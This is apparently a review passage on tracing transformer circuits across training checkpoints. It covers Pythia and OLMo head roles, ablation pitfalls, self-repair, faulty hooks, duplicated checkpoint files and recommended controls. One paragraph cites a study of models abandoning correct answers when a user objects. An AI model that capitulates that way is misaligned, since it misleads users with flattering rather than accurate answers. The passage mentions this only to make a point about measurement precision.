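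For indirect objects, this test is stricter than it looks because the twin contains evidence for the wrong name. If the intact logit difference is 4.0, corrupting every edge would take it to about −4.0, not to 0. A circuit that reaches 3.2 has therefore recovered 7.2 of the 8 logits between −4.0 and 4.0.

Performance varies during training, so the circuit has to explain a different amount at each checkpoint. Early on, when the model can barely do the task, 80% of its performance is close to zero, and Tigges and colleagues warn that these early circuits are generally not meaningful. A single cut-off can also exaggerate changes in size. If 50 edges reach 79% and the next useful edge ranks 80th, raising the requirement by one point increases the circuit from 50 edges to 80. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes measures that avoid this by using the whole curve of faithfulness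 against circuit size, including the area under the curve and the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness.

### When the behaviours and their heads appeared

Tigges and colleagues measured task performance in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and looked for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. Each model has 154 checkpoints over 300 billion training tokens. All but the smallest model ended at about the same performance. Larger models learned faster only up to a point. On the task of identifying indirect objects, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter model.

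The heads that support these tasks also appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion training tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had found, and the ability to do the greater-than task emerged immediately afterward. Successor heads, which make "Friday" more likely after "Thursday" and also help with the greater-than task, formed at around the same time as induction heads. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement in identifying indirect objects. Copy-suppression heads appeared in the same period, but their speed of formation and strength varied more.

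This agreement is fairly coarse. After step 512, Pythia's next checkpoint is at step 1,000, and later ones are 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens, apart. Name movers appeared over a period of about four checkpoints, so the data can't show much about the order of events within that period. All the models also trained on the same data, which could explain some of the similarity.

Tigges and colleagues identified heads by what they do, so these times don't come from ablation either. For instance, they tested whether a head's weights, given a name, put that name among the top five predictions. They summed such scores over the heads in each checkpoint's circuit. The sum for successor heads eventually fell, but performance on the greater-than task didn't. One explanation they offer is that fewer heads performed this function, each with a larger effect on the output.

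### Heads change roles while the steps remain

In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, head 9 in layer 5, lost its successor behaviour towards the end of training, while head 0 in layer 11 became better at it. Task performance stayed stable throughout.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues used path patching, which alters what one head passes to a chosen later component and leaves its other connections alone. They measured three connections in the indirect-object circuit: from name movers and copy-suppression heads to the output, from S-inhibition heads to name movers, and from induction and duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads. For each, they calculated

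$$\rho(t) = \frac{\sum_{h\in R_t}|e_h(t)|}{\sum_{h}|e_h(t)|}$$

where $e_h(t)$ is the effect of ablating head $h$'s contribution to that connection at checkpoint $t$, and $R_t$ is the set of heads that fit the role at that checkpoint. The set can change, so $\rho$ follows the role and not any particular head.

The share was above 70% for the connection to the output and generally above 50% for the other two. None of the shares shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles. This held in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the 160-million-parameter model worked without duplicate-token heads.

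This is good evidence that the main steps persisted, but it doesn't rule out other changes. The results are shares, so they would stay the same if every effect halved. Heads that fit no known role supplied up to about half of some connections, and they could have changed what they do without affecting the result. The test for the earliest step was lenient, since a head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score to pass. Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability only on this task, which has an unusually clear sequence of steps.

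Circuit membership was less stable. Tigges and colleagues measured it with Jaccard similarity, the number of nodes that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 50 nodes with 40 in common score 40/60, or 0.67. Similarity between checkpoints was higher and steadier in larger models than in those with 70 million and 160 million parameters. The gendered-pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training. Similarity to the final circuit rose over time for all the tasks, though nodes continued to enter and leave.

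Larger models generally had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and average number of nodes was 0.72 for both indirect objects and agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for pronouns, though each figure is based on only a few model sizes. Within a single model, circuit size sometimes stayed flat and sometimes varied a lot, with no clear pattern. Edges with scores close to the cut-off could account for some of that variation and some of the turnover in nodes.

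### Before the circuit had formed

Tigges and colleagues calculated these shares only from when every kind of head was present. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the earlier period and found a different arrangement. At step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on only 32% of prompts, well below chance, and the average logit difference was −0.75. Meanwhile, its loss on ordinary text kept falling.

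At this stage some heads were copying the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin used separate prompts to choose a set of these heads, then replaced their outputs with averages from sentences in which no name repeats. The logit difference rose by 0.80, so the model did better without these heads' normal output. Replacing the entire residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.95 at step 2,000 and lowered it by 4.12 at the end of training. Random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects. A training curve of only the effect's size would show steady growth but not the change in sign.

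In the finished model, head 9 in layer 8 does the most to suppress the repeated name, and replacing its output with an average lowers the logit difference by 2.66, from 3.79 to 1.13. Dahiya and Blondin also examined this head at earlier checkpoints and found that the share of its attention on the second mention of the name rose from under 1% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000 and 93% by the end of training.

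They then copied the finished head's weights into the model from step 2,000. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, about a third of the way to its final value, and the same change recovered 68% and 41% in two larger models. The early models evidently already held much of the information this head uses. The result also suggests that the relevant directions in the residual stream had not moved very far, because weights from the end of training could still read them. Tigges and colleagues' conclusion about a stable algorithm therefore applies only after the circuit has formed.

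### Following a head or following a role

A study of agreement shows how misleading the curve for one head could be. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, gave Pythia-1B sentences such as "The key to the cabinet", each paired with a version whose subject has the other number. Let $G$ be the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. If mean-ablating a component changes $G$ to $G_{avg}$, and giving it its activity from the paired sentence changes $G$ to $G_{swap}$, then

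$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G-G_{avg}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G-G_{swap}}{G-G_{pair}}$$

where $G_{pair}$ is the same difference, for the same two verbs, when the model reads the paired sentence. In the finished model $G$ was 3.48 and $G_{pair}$ was −3.48. Ablating head 7 in layer 13 reduced $G$ to 1.15, a necessity of 67%. Swapping its activity took $G$ to −1.25, a sufficiency of 68%.

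Early in training, two heads in layer 15 carried almost all of this information instead. By step 18,000 the layer-13 head was the most important. The model's accuracy fell only from 99% at step 2,000 to 95% at the end. A curve of the leading early head's influence would suggest that the model had largely stopped tracking the subject's number, when it was only using different heads to do so. Yao and colleagues also followed ten training runs of Pythia-410M. No model they examined had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end.

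The neurons that fed those heads changed less. At step 18,000 in Pythia-1B, 21 neurons at the subject were enough to reach at least 50% necessity and sufficiency, and 18 of them were still in the corresponding set at the end of training. Many neurons that had sent their information through layer 15 by then sent it through the layer-13 head. Whether "the circuit" persisted therefore depends on whether a researcher follows the neurons, the heads or the steps.

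In this invented example of a handover, head A performs a task early in training, head B performs it at the end, and in between either head can perform it alone. The figures are drops in logit difference.

| Heads removed | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| A and B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Ablating head A alone at each checkpoint shows its influence disappearing, while ablating head B alone shows its influence emerging. Halfway through, neither head seems to matter much. Only ablating both heads together shows that the model depended equally on the function they share at all three checkpoints.

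Following a role means finding the heads that perform it at each checkpoint and ablating them together. The role has to be defined without reference to particular heads, for example as copying the name a head attends to. Researchers also need a threshold for including a head. Tigges and colleagues required a score above 10%, so a head that goes from 9% to 11% joins the group although little has changed. If researchers choose heads by their ablation effects, they need to measure the group's effect on different prompts, or including heads whose effects were large by chance will inflate it.

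A simple alternative is to list every head that holds the role at any checkpoint and ablate all of them at every checkpoint. The set then stays fixed, so selection can't create a trend. However, a longer list removes more unrelated computation, so this method needs a matched control of the same size. A curve for a single named head is still the right choice for questions about that head, such as Dahiya and Blondin's question of when the finished model's main suppressing head became active.

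### Information-flow routes in OLMo

Finding a circuit by intervention at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute in larger models. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) therefore followed the 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs of OLMo-7B without interventions. It used information-flow routes, a method designed to need only one ordinary run of the model (Ferrando and Voita, 2024, *Information Flow Routes*).

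The method starts from the final residual-stream vector and works backward. At each node, the vector $y$ is a sum of incoming vectors $z_1,\dots,z_m$, one for each edge. Each edge gets a score for how close its vector is to the sum:

$$p_j = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j-y\|_1,\;0\big), \qquad \text{importance}_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The method keeps edges above a threshold and repeats the calculation from the nodes they lead back to.

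Hakimi and colleagues applied this to 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada, at 40 checkpoints. They called a head general if it was often on the route for all kinds of token, and gave narrower labels to heads that appeared only for the answers to one relation or one fact. Between 20 billion training tokens and the end of training, the number of heads with any role rose from 113 to 423. The number of general heads rose from 94 to 233, and the number specific to a single answer rose from 11 to 99. From one checkpoint to the next, a general head had a 95% chance of staying general, while a head specific to a single answer had a 48% chance of keeping its role and a 29% chance of losing it without taking on another.

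These figures support Tigges and colleagues' finding that heads change roles, but the definitions probably exaggerate how often. A head counted as answer-specific if it was on the route for the answer to just one fact. In a relation with 14 facts and one-token answers, a head on the route for one fact is active on 7% of them, below the 10% cut-off for a relation-level role, but a head on the route for two is active on 14% and changes category. Small fluctuations in importance can therefore look like changes of role. Hakimi and colleagues also report a Jaccard similarity of only 0.2 between the answer-specific heads in the last intermediate checkpoint and those in the finished model, but the two are about 1.9 trillion training tokens apart.

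MLPs looked much more stable than heads and mostly remained general. Hakimi and colleagues say this may be because they used a higher threshold for MLPs and treated each MLP, with its thousands of neurons, as a single component.

They also state that information-flow routes avoid self-repair. This is true in a narrow sense, because the method observes the intact model, so there is no ablation for the network to compensate for. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers in GPT-2 small, backup heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. That result alone would lead readers to underestimate what the name movers normally do.

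But the routes also can't show whether the model depends on a head. Two heads that carry the same information can both be on the route even if the model could do without either one alone, and a backup head that is inactive in the intact model won't appear at all. Self-repair makes it harder to measure a head's normal contribution, but it also affects which heads the model depends on, and the routes don't capture it.

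The scores don't depend on what later layers do with a vector, either. Suppose two edges bring the vectors (3, 1) and (1, −1) to a node, where their sum is (4, 0). The first scores 2 and the second 0, so the method leaves the second out of the route. Removing it would change the sum to (3, 1), which could matter a lot if later layers use the second number. The method also doesn't compare a right answer with a wrong one, so a high score doesn't show whether a head helps. And it treats attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't trace what made a head attend where it did. It therefore misses the main effect of the S-inhibition heads, which is to change where other heads attend.

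Ferrando and Voita found that the routes for indirect objects in GPT-2 small consisted largely of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, plus several that were active on every prompt. When they subtracted the results for sentences without a repeated name, these general heads disappeared. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both routes and path patching to study multilingual models, likewise describes how routes tend to find larger circuits and more generic components than path patching does. Hakimi and colleagues didn't subtract a comparison prompt, so many of their general heads may have little to do with recalling facts.

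They say that patching at 40 checkpoints of a model this size would have taken too much compute. That is reasonable for a full search, since ablating all 1,056 components separately on 160 facts at 40 checkpoints takes about 6.8 million runs. Checking the labels would take far less compute. Ablating the heads in each of the four roles as a group would take 25,600 runs, plus the same number for one set of matched controls. This would show whether the model came to depend more on answer-specific heads as their number grew.

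## Experiments that test ablation itself

An ablation can get the size of an effect wrong and still show the right trend, as long as it is off by the same factor at every checkpoint. If other components always make up for half of the damage, every point on the curve is half as high as it should be, but the curve still rises and falls at the right checkpoints. If that factor changes during training, it distorts the trend. Suppose a head contributes 2 logits throughout training, and other components make up for 25% of the damage from ablating it at an early checkpoint and 75% at a late one. The measured effect falls from 1.5 logits to 0.5, although the head's contribution never changed.

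Most of the experiments in this section used fully trained models. They still help researchers interpret training curves, because they show what each error depends on, and a researcher can check whether that changes between checkpoints.

### Self-repair hides what a head contributes

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair when they removed the name movers from the circuit for indirect object identification and backup heads took over. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair more systematically in 2024 and traced part of it to the final rescaling of the residual stream. Removing a large vector makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that is left. They traced another part to a few late neurons that normally oppose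 a head's output and oppose it less once the head is gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) report in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that Rushing and Nanda concluded self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ablation can find the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

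Gong and colleagues then ranked the other 141 heads in several ways and checked how high the eight backups placed. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Heads ranked by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect when ablated alone | 0.60 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.67 |
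| Effect once the name movers are gone | 0.76 |
| Growth between the first effect and the third | 0.94 |

The last row is their method. Let $z_M$ be the model's logits after removing a set of heads $M$, $S$ the set of name movers, and $\mathcal{E}$ the average size of a change in the logits. The score of head $u$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}})$$

The first term alone gives high ranks to many heads that matter whether or not the name movers are present. Subtracting the second term removes those heads from the high ranks. To check whether any large disturbance would do the same, Gong and colleagues removed 16 other sets of three heads, at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage. The AUC then averaged only 0.40.

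They also measured how much the backups compensate for losing the name movers. After removing the name movers, they froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that the backups couldn't respond. This increased the drop by 0.57, from 0.28 to about 0.85, so the ordinary ablation showed only a third of the drop that occurs without the backups' response.

The method works less well where nobody has mapped the circuit in advance. Its scores correlated positively with the freezing test in eleven of twelve further tests, which covered four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Freezing is probably better for plotting a training curve. A researcher can ablate a head twice at every checkpoint, once with the other components free to respond and once with them frozen, and plot the difference as a separate curve.

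### Self-repair during fine-tuning

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, measured self-repair while a model was still learning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect object identification for up to 100 epochs and followed one name mover, head 9 in layer 9. Following Rushing and Nanda, they split the result of an ablation into two parts:

$$\text{change in logit difference} \approx -\,\text{direct effect} + \text{self-repair}$$

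The direct effect is what the head itself adds to the logit difference. If the direct effect is 2.0 and self-repair is 0.5, ablation lowers the logit difference by 1.5. If the direct effect grows to 4.0 and self-repair to 3.0, ablation lowers the logit difference by only 1.0, even though the direct effect has doubled.

Chhabra and colleagues found that self-repair of this head grew roughly linearly with fine-tuning until an abrupt shift. They call the result preliminary, and it covers one head on one task. It also needs correcting for scale. The model's average logit difference rose from 6.3 after one epoch to 26.8 after a hundred, so self-repair measured in logits could have grown just because the model's logit differences did. Self-repair distorts a training curve when it changes as a share of the direct effect, and we can't tell from logits alone whether it did.

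Their other results make a change in the share plausible. After three epochs, head 10 in layer 10, originally a backup, behaved like an ordinary name mover, and its direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. A head that already contributes in the intact model may have less to add when another is removed. But the heads that work against the correct name also became stronger, so their opposition has more room to shrink after an ablation. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, helped more backups form, but they didn't test this.

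### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that self-repair is a response to damage. Their argument starts by putting every replacement value on one scale.

They used pairs of factual statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the attribute they assert. Let $a$ be a neuron's activity on one prompt and $a'$ its activity on the partner. The midpoint is $m=(a+a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta=a'-a$. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ is then a dose of

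$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

At a dose of $\lambda=+1$, the neuron keeps its own value. At 0, it takes the midpoint between its own value and its partner's, so it no longer distinguishes the two prompts. At −1, it takes its partner's value. The neuron moves a fraction $k=(1-\lambda)/2$ of the way from its own value to its partner's.

Zeroing a feature gives whatever dose the data happen to imply. Suppose a feature is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner at one checkpoint, and 6 and 0 at a later one:

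| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on the true and false prompt | 3, 1 | 6, 0 |
| Size of the contrast | 2 | 6 |
| Zeroing on the true prompt: dose | −2 | −1 |
| Fraction of the contrast moved | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Zeroing on the false prompt: dose | +2 | +1 |
| Fraction of the contrast moved | −0.5 | 0 |

On the true prompt, zeroing the feature at the earlier checkpoint removes 1.5 times the contrast, which overshoots the feature's value on the false prompt. At the later checkpoint, zeroing removes exactly 1.0 times the contrast, so the feature takes its value on the false prompt. On the false prompt, zeroing at the earlier checkpoint moves the feature half a contrast in the wrong direction, away from its value on the true prompt, and zeroing at the later checkpoint has no effect.

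For example, suppose the feature adds its activity, with a constant weight of 1, to the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false". Between checkpoints, the ablation effect on the true prompt doubles from 3 to 6, but the feature's contribution to telling the two prompts apart triples, because the difference in its activity between them grows from 2 to 6.

Testing both prompts fixes this. On the false prompt at the earlier checkpoint, zeroing lowers the same difference by 1, which helps the right answer. The average effect in favour of the right answer is then (3 − 1)/2 = 1 at the earlier checkpoint and (6 − 0)/2 = 3 at the later one. In general, for a constant weight $w$,

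$$\tfrac12\big[w(a-v) - w(a'-v)\big] = \tfrac12\,w(a-a')$$

and the replacement value $v$ drops out. This holds only while the output responds linearly, but it is a cheap safeguard.

Mean ablation has a milder version of the same problem. If the reference set contains equally many true and false statements, its average lies near the midpoint, so the average dose is close to 0. But the formula for a single pair's dose divides by that pair's contrast, so a small contrast can produce a very large dose. The largest in Ahmad and colleagues' data was 5.1. When resampling from a balanced set, there are roughly equal chances that the donor prompt has the same answer, which changes little, or the opposite answer, which swaps the feature. As a feature's contrast grows during training, all of these doses shift, even though the code stays the same.

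### A standing opposition

With this scale, Ahmad and colleagues could turn a neuron down gradually instead of deleting it. In each of four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two core neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the true-or-false verdict. They then identified directions elsewhere in the model whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. At each setting of the core neurons, they measured a direction's contribution by replacing its activity with its value on the partner prompt, where the core neurons had the same setting.

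Within the natural range, from −1 to +1, the contribution of direction $r$ was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues call this the affine law because "affine" describes a straight line that need not pass through zero. $\text{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes when the core carries no information, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the direction responds to the core's signal. Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Sixteen of these were relays, which have a positive slope and pass the core's signal on, and the other 52 were counterweights, which have a negative slope and oppose it. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½, where they explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

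One neuron in layer 38 of Google's Gemma-2-9B shows what this means for self-repair. In the intact model, its net contribution to the verdict is −2.1, which counts against the right answer. When the core takes its partner's value, the contribution is +1.1. A straight line between the two passes through about −0.5 at a dose of 0, so removing the core's signal would improve the neuron's contribution by about 1.6. Ahmad and colleagues' explanation is that the neuron was already opposing the core, and that this opposition shrinks when the core's signal is removed. An experimenter who saw only the deletion would conclude instead that the neuron was compensating for the loss.

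Rescaling the residual stream can't explain such a result, because multiplying a contribution by a positive number never changes its sign. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that rescaling accounts for at most 4.5% of the change in the directions they checked.

The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because almost any smooth response is nearly straight over a short range. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't exclude other smooth curves. Beyond a full swap, the responses level off. Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one task, and they don't rule out components that do nothing until an ablation activates them.

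In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect objects, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues describe backup heads in the same circuit as dormant. The two descriptions can be compatible. In the intact model the dose is 1, so a direction contributes $\text{own}_r+\gamma_r$. If these terms are +1 and −1, the total is 0, and ablating that direction alone does nothing. At a dose of 0, the same direction contributes 1, so it would look exactly like a dormant backup even though it was coupled to the core from the start. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups responded more when more of the name movers were removed, as expected if their response is proportional.

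For training curves, the attraction of this account is that $\gamma_r$ can be measured at each checkpoint. Ahmad and colleagues did something close to this when they compared the instruction-tuned models with their base versions, on statements that both versions judged correctly. The directions they followed already responded in the same way in the base models. But the share of the damage that they undid was very different:

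| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral-7B | 24–25% | 8–11% |

In Qwen and Mistral, the amount of repair grew but its share fell, because the verdict became much stronger. This is the best evidence here that self-repair can distort a trend. If other components undo 25% of the damage at one checkpoint and 10% at the next, the measured effect of a neuron with a constant contribution will rise from 75% to 90% of its true effect, and its contribution will seem to grow by a fifth.

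### Ablating the wrong thing

Errors in code can be harder to notice than self-repair. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes one that its author found in an existing implementation. Researchers usually ablate a head with a hook, a function that changes activations while the model runs. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by an output matrix, which mixes the heads together. To remove one head, the hook has to zero its 64 numbers before the multiplication. The faulty hook zeroed 64 numbers afterwards, so it removed a small part of every head's contribution.

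On a copying task, the effects measured with the faulty hook and the correct one had a correlation of only 0.057 across all 144 heads, and the two top-five lists of most important heads did not overlap. The faulty code ran without errors and gave a plausible ranking.

A training curve wouldn't expose such a mistake. Although the code stays the same, the output matrix changes as the model learns, which changes what those 64 numbers represent. This could produce a smooth curve that agrees across prompts but has nothing to do with the head. Short tests of the code expose the mistake by checking that the hook zeroes the right numbers and leaves the others unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output.

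Numerical precision and generation software can also alter results. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* classified whether models gave up correct answers when a user objected. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed 10% to 12% of the labels, even with the same weights and prompts. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, produced repetitive loops in 13% of cases when run through the software needed for ablation, compared with under 1% in the ordinary software. The study therefore used the same software for both intact and ablated models. Comparisons between training checkpoints need the same consistency, which is lost if, for instance, a researcher loads large late checkpoints in lower precision to save memory.

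### Floors, held-out prompts and random heads

The choice of output measure can also create a trend. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2 small got none of 200 addition problems right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, but ablating a head there may reduce the model's confidence without changing its answer. The log-probability of the right answer averaged −7.44 nats on addition and −0.83 on copying, so it could rise or fall on either task.

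Nearly every ability starts at zero accuracy, where ablating a feature can't lower accuracy, whatever the feature does. Once the model begins to succeed, the ablation effect can grow, so the feature seems to become important just as the ability appears. The effect may shrink again when accuracy is near 100%.

Using the same prompts to select heads and to measure them adds another bias, which affects some checkpoints more than others. Suppose several heads have a true effect of 0.3 at every checkpoint. A researcher picks the ones with the largest measured effects at the last checkpoint, where chance error raises their average to 0.4. Much of that error doesn't carry over to earlier checkpoints, even on the same prompts, so their average there is closer to 0.3 and the curve rises at the end. Measuring on held-out prompts removes the bias. The bias would have been small in this study, since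 the rankings from the two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.974, but it could be large with a noisier task or fewer prompts.

On held-out prompts, the study's five selected heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats, against 0.029 for the 1,000 random draws and 0.051 for the 1,000 draws matched by layer. The second comparison matters because four of the five heads were in the first two layers, so a difference between layers could have passed for a difference between heads. No draw of either kind matched the selected heads. With $B$ draws, of which $k$ do at least as well as the selected heads,

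$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

so the reported 0.001 is the lowest value that 1,000 draws can give.

Each draw in these controls averages single-head effects that the study had already measured, so the controls needed no extra model runs. They therefore apply only to removing heads one at a time. A control for removing five heads together would need new runs for each draw, because self-repair or overlap between heads can change the combined effect.

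A control can also pass on one model and fail on another. The selected heads were reliably more important for copying than for arithmetic in DistilGPT2 (p = 0.001), but not in the larger GPT-2 small. Checkpoints of one model could differ in the same way. If a head matters to every task early in training and mainly to one task later, its effect on that one task might stay flat, so its effect on an unrelated task should also be measured at each checkpoint.

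### Pathways the model doesn't use

As Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, ablating or patching a direction also risks changing the output through a dormant pathway, one that is inactive in normal use.

A toy model with three internal values shows how. Let $h_1$ and $h_3$ both equal the input, which is either +1 or −1. Let $h_2$ always be 0, and let the output be $h_2+h_3$. The input affects the output only through $h_3$, because $h_2$ is constant and the output doesn't depend on $h_1$.

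Now ablate the direction $d=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. On an input of +1, the activation $(1,0,1)$ becomes

$$(1,0,1)-\tfrac12(1,1,0)=(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,1)$$

and the output falls from 1 to ½. Half of the output seems to depend on this direction, yet zeroing $h_1$ or $h_2$ separately changes nothing. The ablation used the variation in $h_1$ to push $h_2$ to a value it never takes.

The error can grow during training. If $h_1$ becomes twice as large, the same ablation moves $h_2$ to −1 and the output falls to 0. The measured effect doubles from ½ to 1, although the path from input to output has not changed.

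Real networks can contain many numbers like $h_1$. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on later layers. A search for the direction with the largest effect can therefore find one that combines an unused signal with a dormant pathway. For an MLP, researchers can use the output weights to remove the part of the direction that later layers can't receive, then repeat the test. If the effect disappears, the direction was misleading. Ahmad and colleagues note that Wu, Geiger and colleagues contested the argument in a reply, so whether such effects should be called an illusion is still in dispute.

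Each change in this example was modest, but the combination made the activation unnatural, since $h_2$ is never −½ in the intact model. Checking that each ablated feature stays within its usual range therefore isn't enough.

### What optimal ablation can and can't fix

Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces a component's activity with the constant that does the least damage. Zero and the mean are also constants, so optimal ablation can't have a larger average effect than zero or mean ablation on the data used to fit it. This makes it useful to plot alongside the effect of zero ablation across checkpoints. If the effect of zeroing a head rises from 1.0 to 2.0 during training while the optimal effect stays at 0.4, the rise comes from the harm done by inserting zeros. If both effects rise together, that explanation is much less likely. Researchers have to refit the constant at each checkpoint,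 preferably on different prompts from those used in the test.

Optimal ablation doesn't solve the other problems. A single constant can't be the midpoint of the feature's values on every pair of prompts. If a feature is 3 and 1 on one pair and 9 and 7 on another, a constant of 5 gives doses of +3 and −3 on the higher prompt of each pair, both far outside the natural range. Other components can also still respond to the ablation, so self-repair remains. The method may even select a constant to which they respond well.

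Replacing the activity with a constant doesn't reveal a dormant pathway either. In the example with three numbers, suppose we replace the activity along $d$ with a constant $c$ instead of zero. For an input $x$, the output is then $x/2+c/\sqrt2$. If inputs of +1 and −1 are equally common, the constant that minimizes squared error is 0, and the output still loses half its size.

### Checkpoints with different labels and the same weights

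All of this assumes that the checkpoints come from different points in training. In *Lagged Coupling*, a study of whether readable directions also control a model's output, Xun (2026) checked this by computing a hash of every weight file before using it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and different files almost never have the same one. In one public copy of Pythia-2.8B, files labelled with different training steps had identical hashes, so Xun discarded the measurements and switched to an intact copy.

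A separate audit, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, examined five generations of the released files. The oldest, published as Pythia-2.7B, had no noticeable problems. In the third generation, every checkpoint was a copy of the final one. In the fifth and current generation, the version trained on deduplicated text is sound, but the standard version has faults that depend on the file format. Two formats contain the same weights at every step, which closely resemble the deduplicated model's final weights. A third format, which splits the weights over several files, contains copies of the deduplicated model's checkpoints from the same steps.

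Loading the first two kinds of file would give a flat training curve at the final value, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the feature had its full influence from the beginning. The third kind would give a realistic curve that belongs to a different model. Comparing file hashes within one run catches the first two kinds but not the third, because files of the third kind differ from step to step. Catching those also requires comparing their hashes with those of related models' files. Checking file sizes or confirming that the files load doesn't catch any of the three.

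A checkpoint's step label can be misleading even when its weights are sound. *Pythia*, an unsigned guide to the released files, reports that three early Pythia runs used batches twice as large as those in later runs, and that their step labels were doubled to match the number of tokens seen. In those runs, the checkpoint labeled "step 1000" came after 500 weight updates. The labels are therefore suitable for plotting an effect against tokens but not against updates.

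### Controls for a comparison of checkpoints

These checks apply to every checkpoint in the comparison, since a control run only on the final model can't show whether an error changed.

| Control | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Hash the weights and measure the loss on ordinary text | Duplicate files, or a loss that doesn't fall early in training |
| Run the same hook tests, software and numerical precision | Any difference between checkpoints |
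| Choose features on one set of prompts and test them on another | A rise that appears only on the first set |
| Use logit differences, with both members of each pair | A trend that exists only in accuracy or on one kind of prompt |
| Compute the doses and try a second replacement value | Doses that drift, or curves that disagree |
| Repeat the ablation with other components frozen | A change in the share that self-repair hides |
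| Ablate many random sets of the same number, size and location | A rise in the controls too |
| Measure an unrelated task | A general loss of performance |

A random-direction control should change the activation by the same amount as the real ablation. In a residual stream with 768 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/768 of an activation's squared length. If the feature under study carries 5%, ablating it removes about 38 times as much, so ablating a random direction will look harmless by comparison. Xun gave every random edit the same length and location as the real one and measured how much random edits typically changed the output. The typical change was about eight times larger in the largest Pythia model than in the smallest, so a fixed threshold for a "real" effect would have been too strict for one or too lenient for the other. The typical change may also differ between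 checkpoints.

Testing for a trend means testing whether the gap between the feature and its controls changed between checkpoints, not whether the effect was significant at each one. An effect can barely reach significance at one checkpoint and barely miss it at another without any real difference between them. Resampling the same prompts at both checkpoints gives a confidence interval for the change. This interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, and measuring that requires runs with several random seeds.

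Changes between checkpoints also go unmeasured. Dahiya and Blondin found that Pythia-160M did worse than chance at identifying indirect objects at step 2,000, but the released checkpoints at that stage are 1,000 steps apart. The Hugging Face user teys7007 retrained the model for *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, saving it every 50 steps through this period. Performance in that run was lowest at step 2,850.

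## Grammar features matched across pretraining checkpoints

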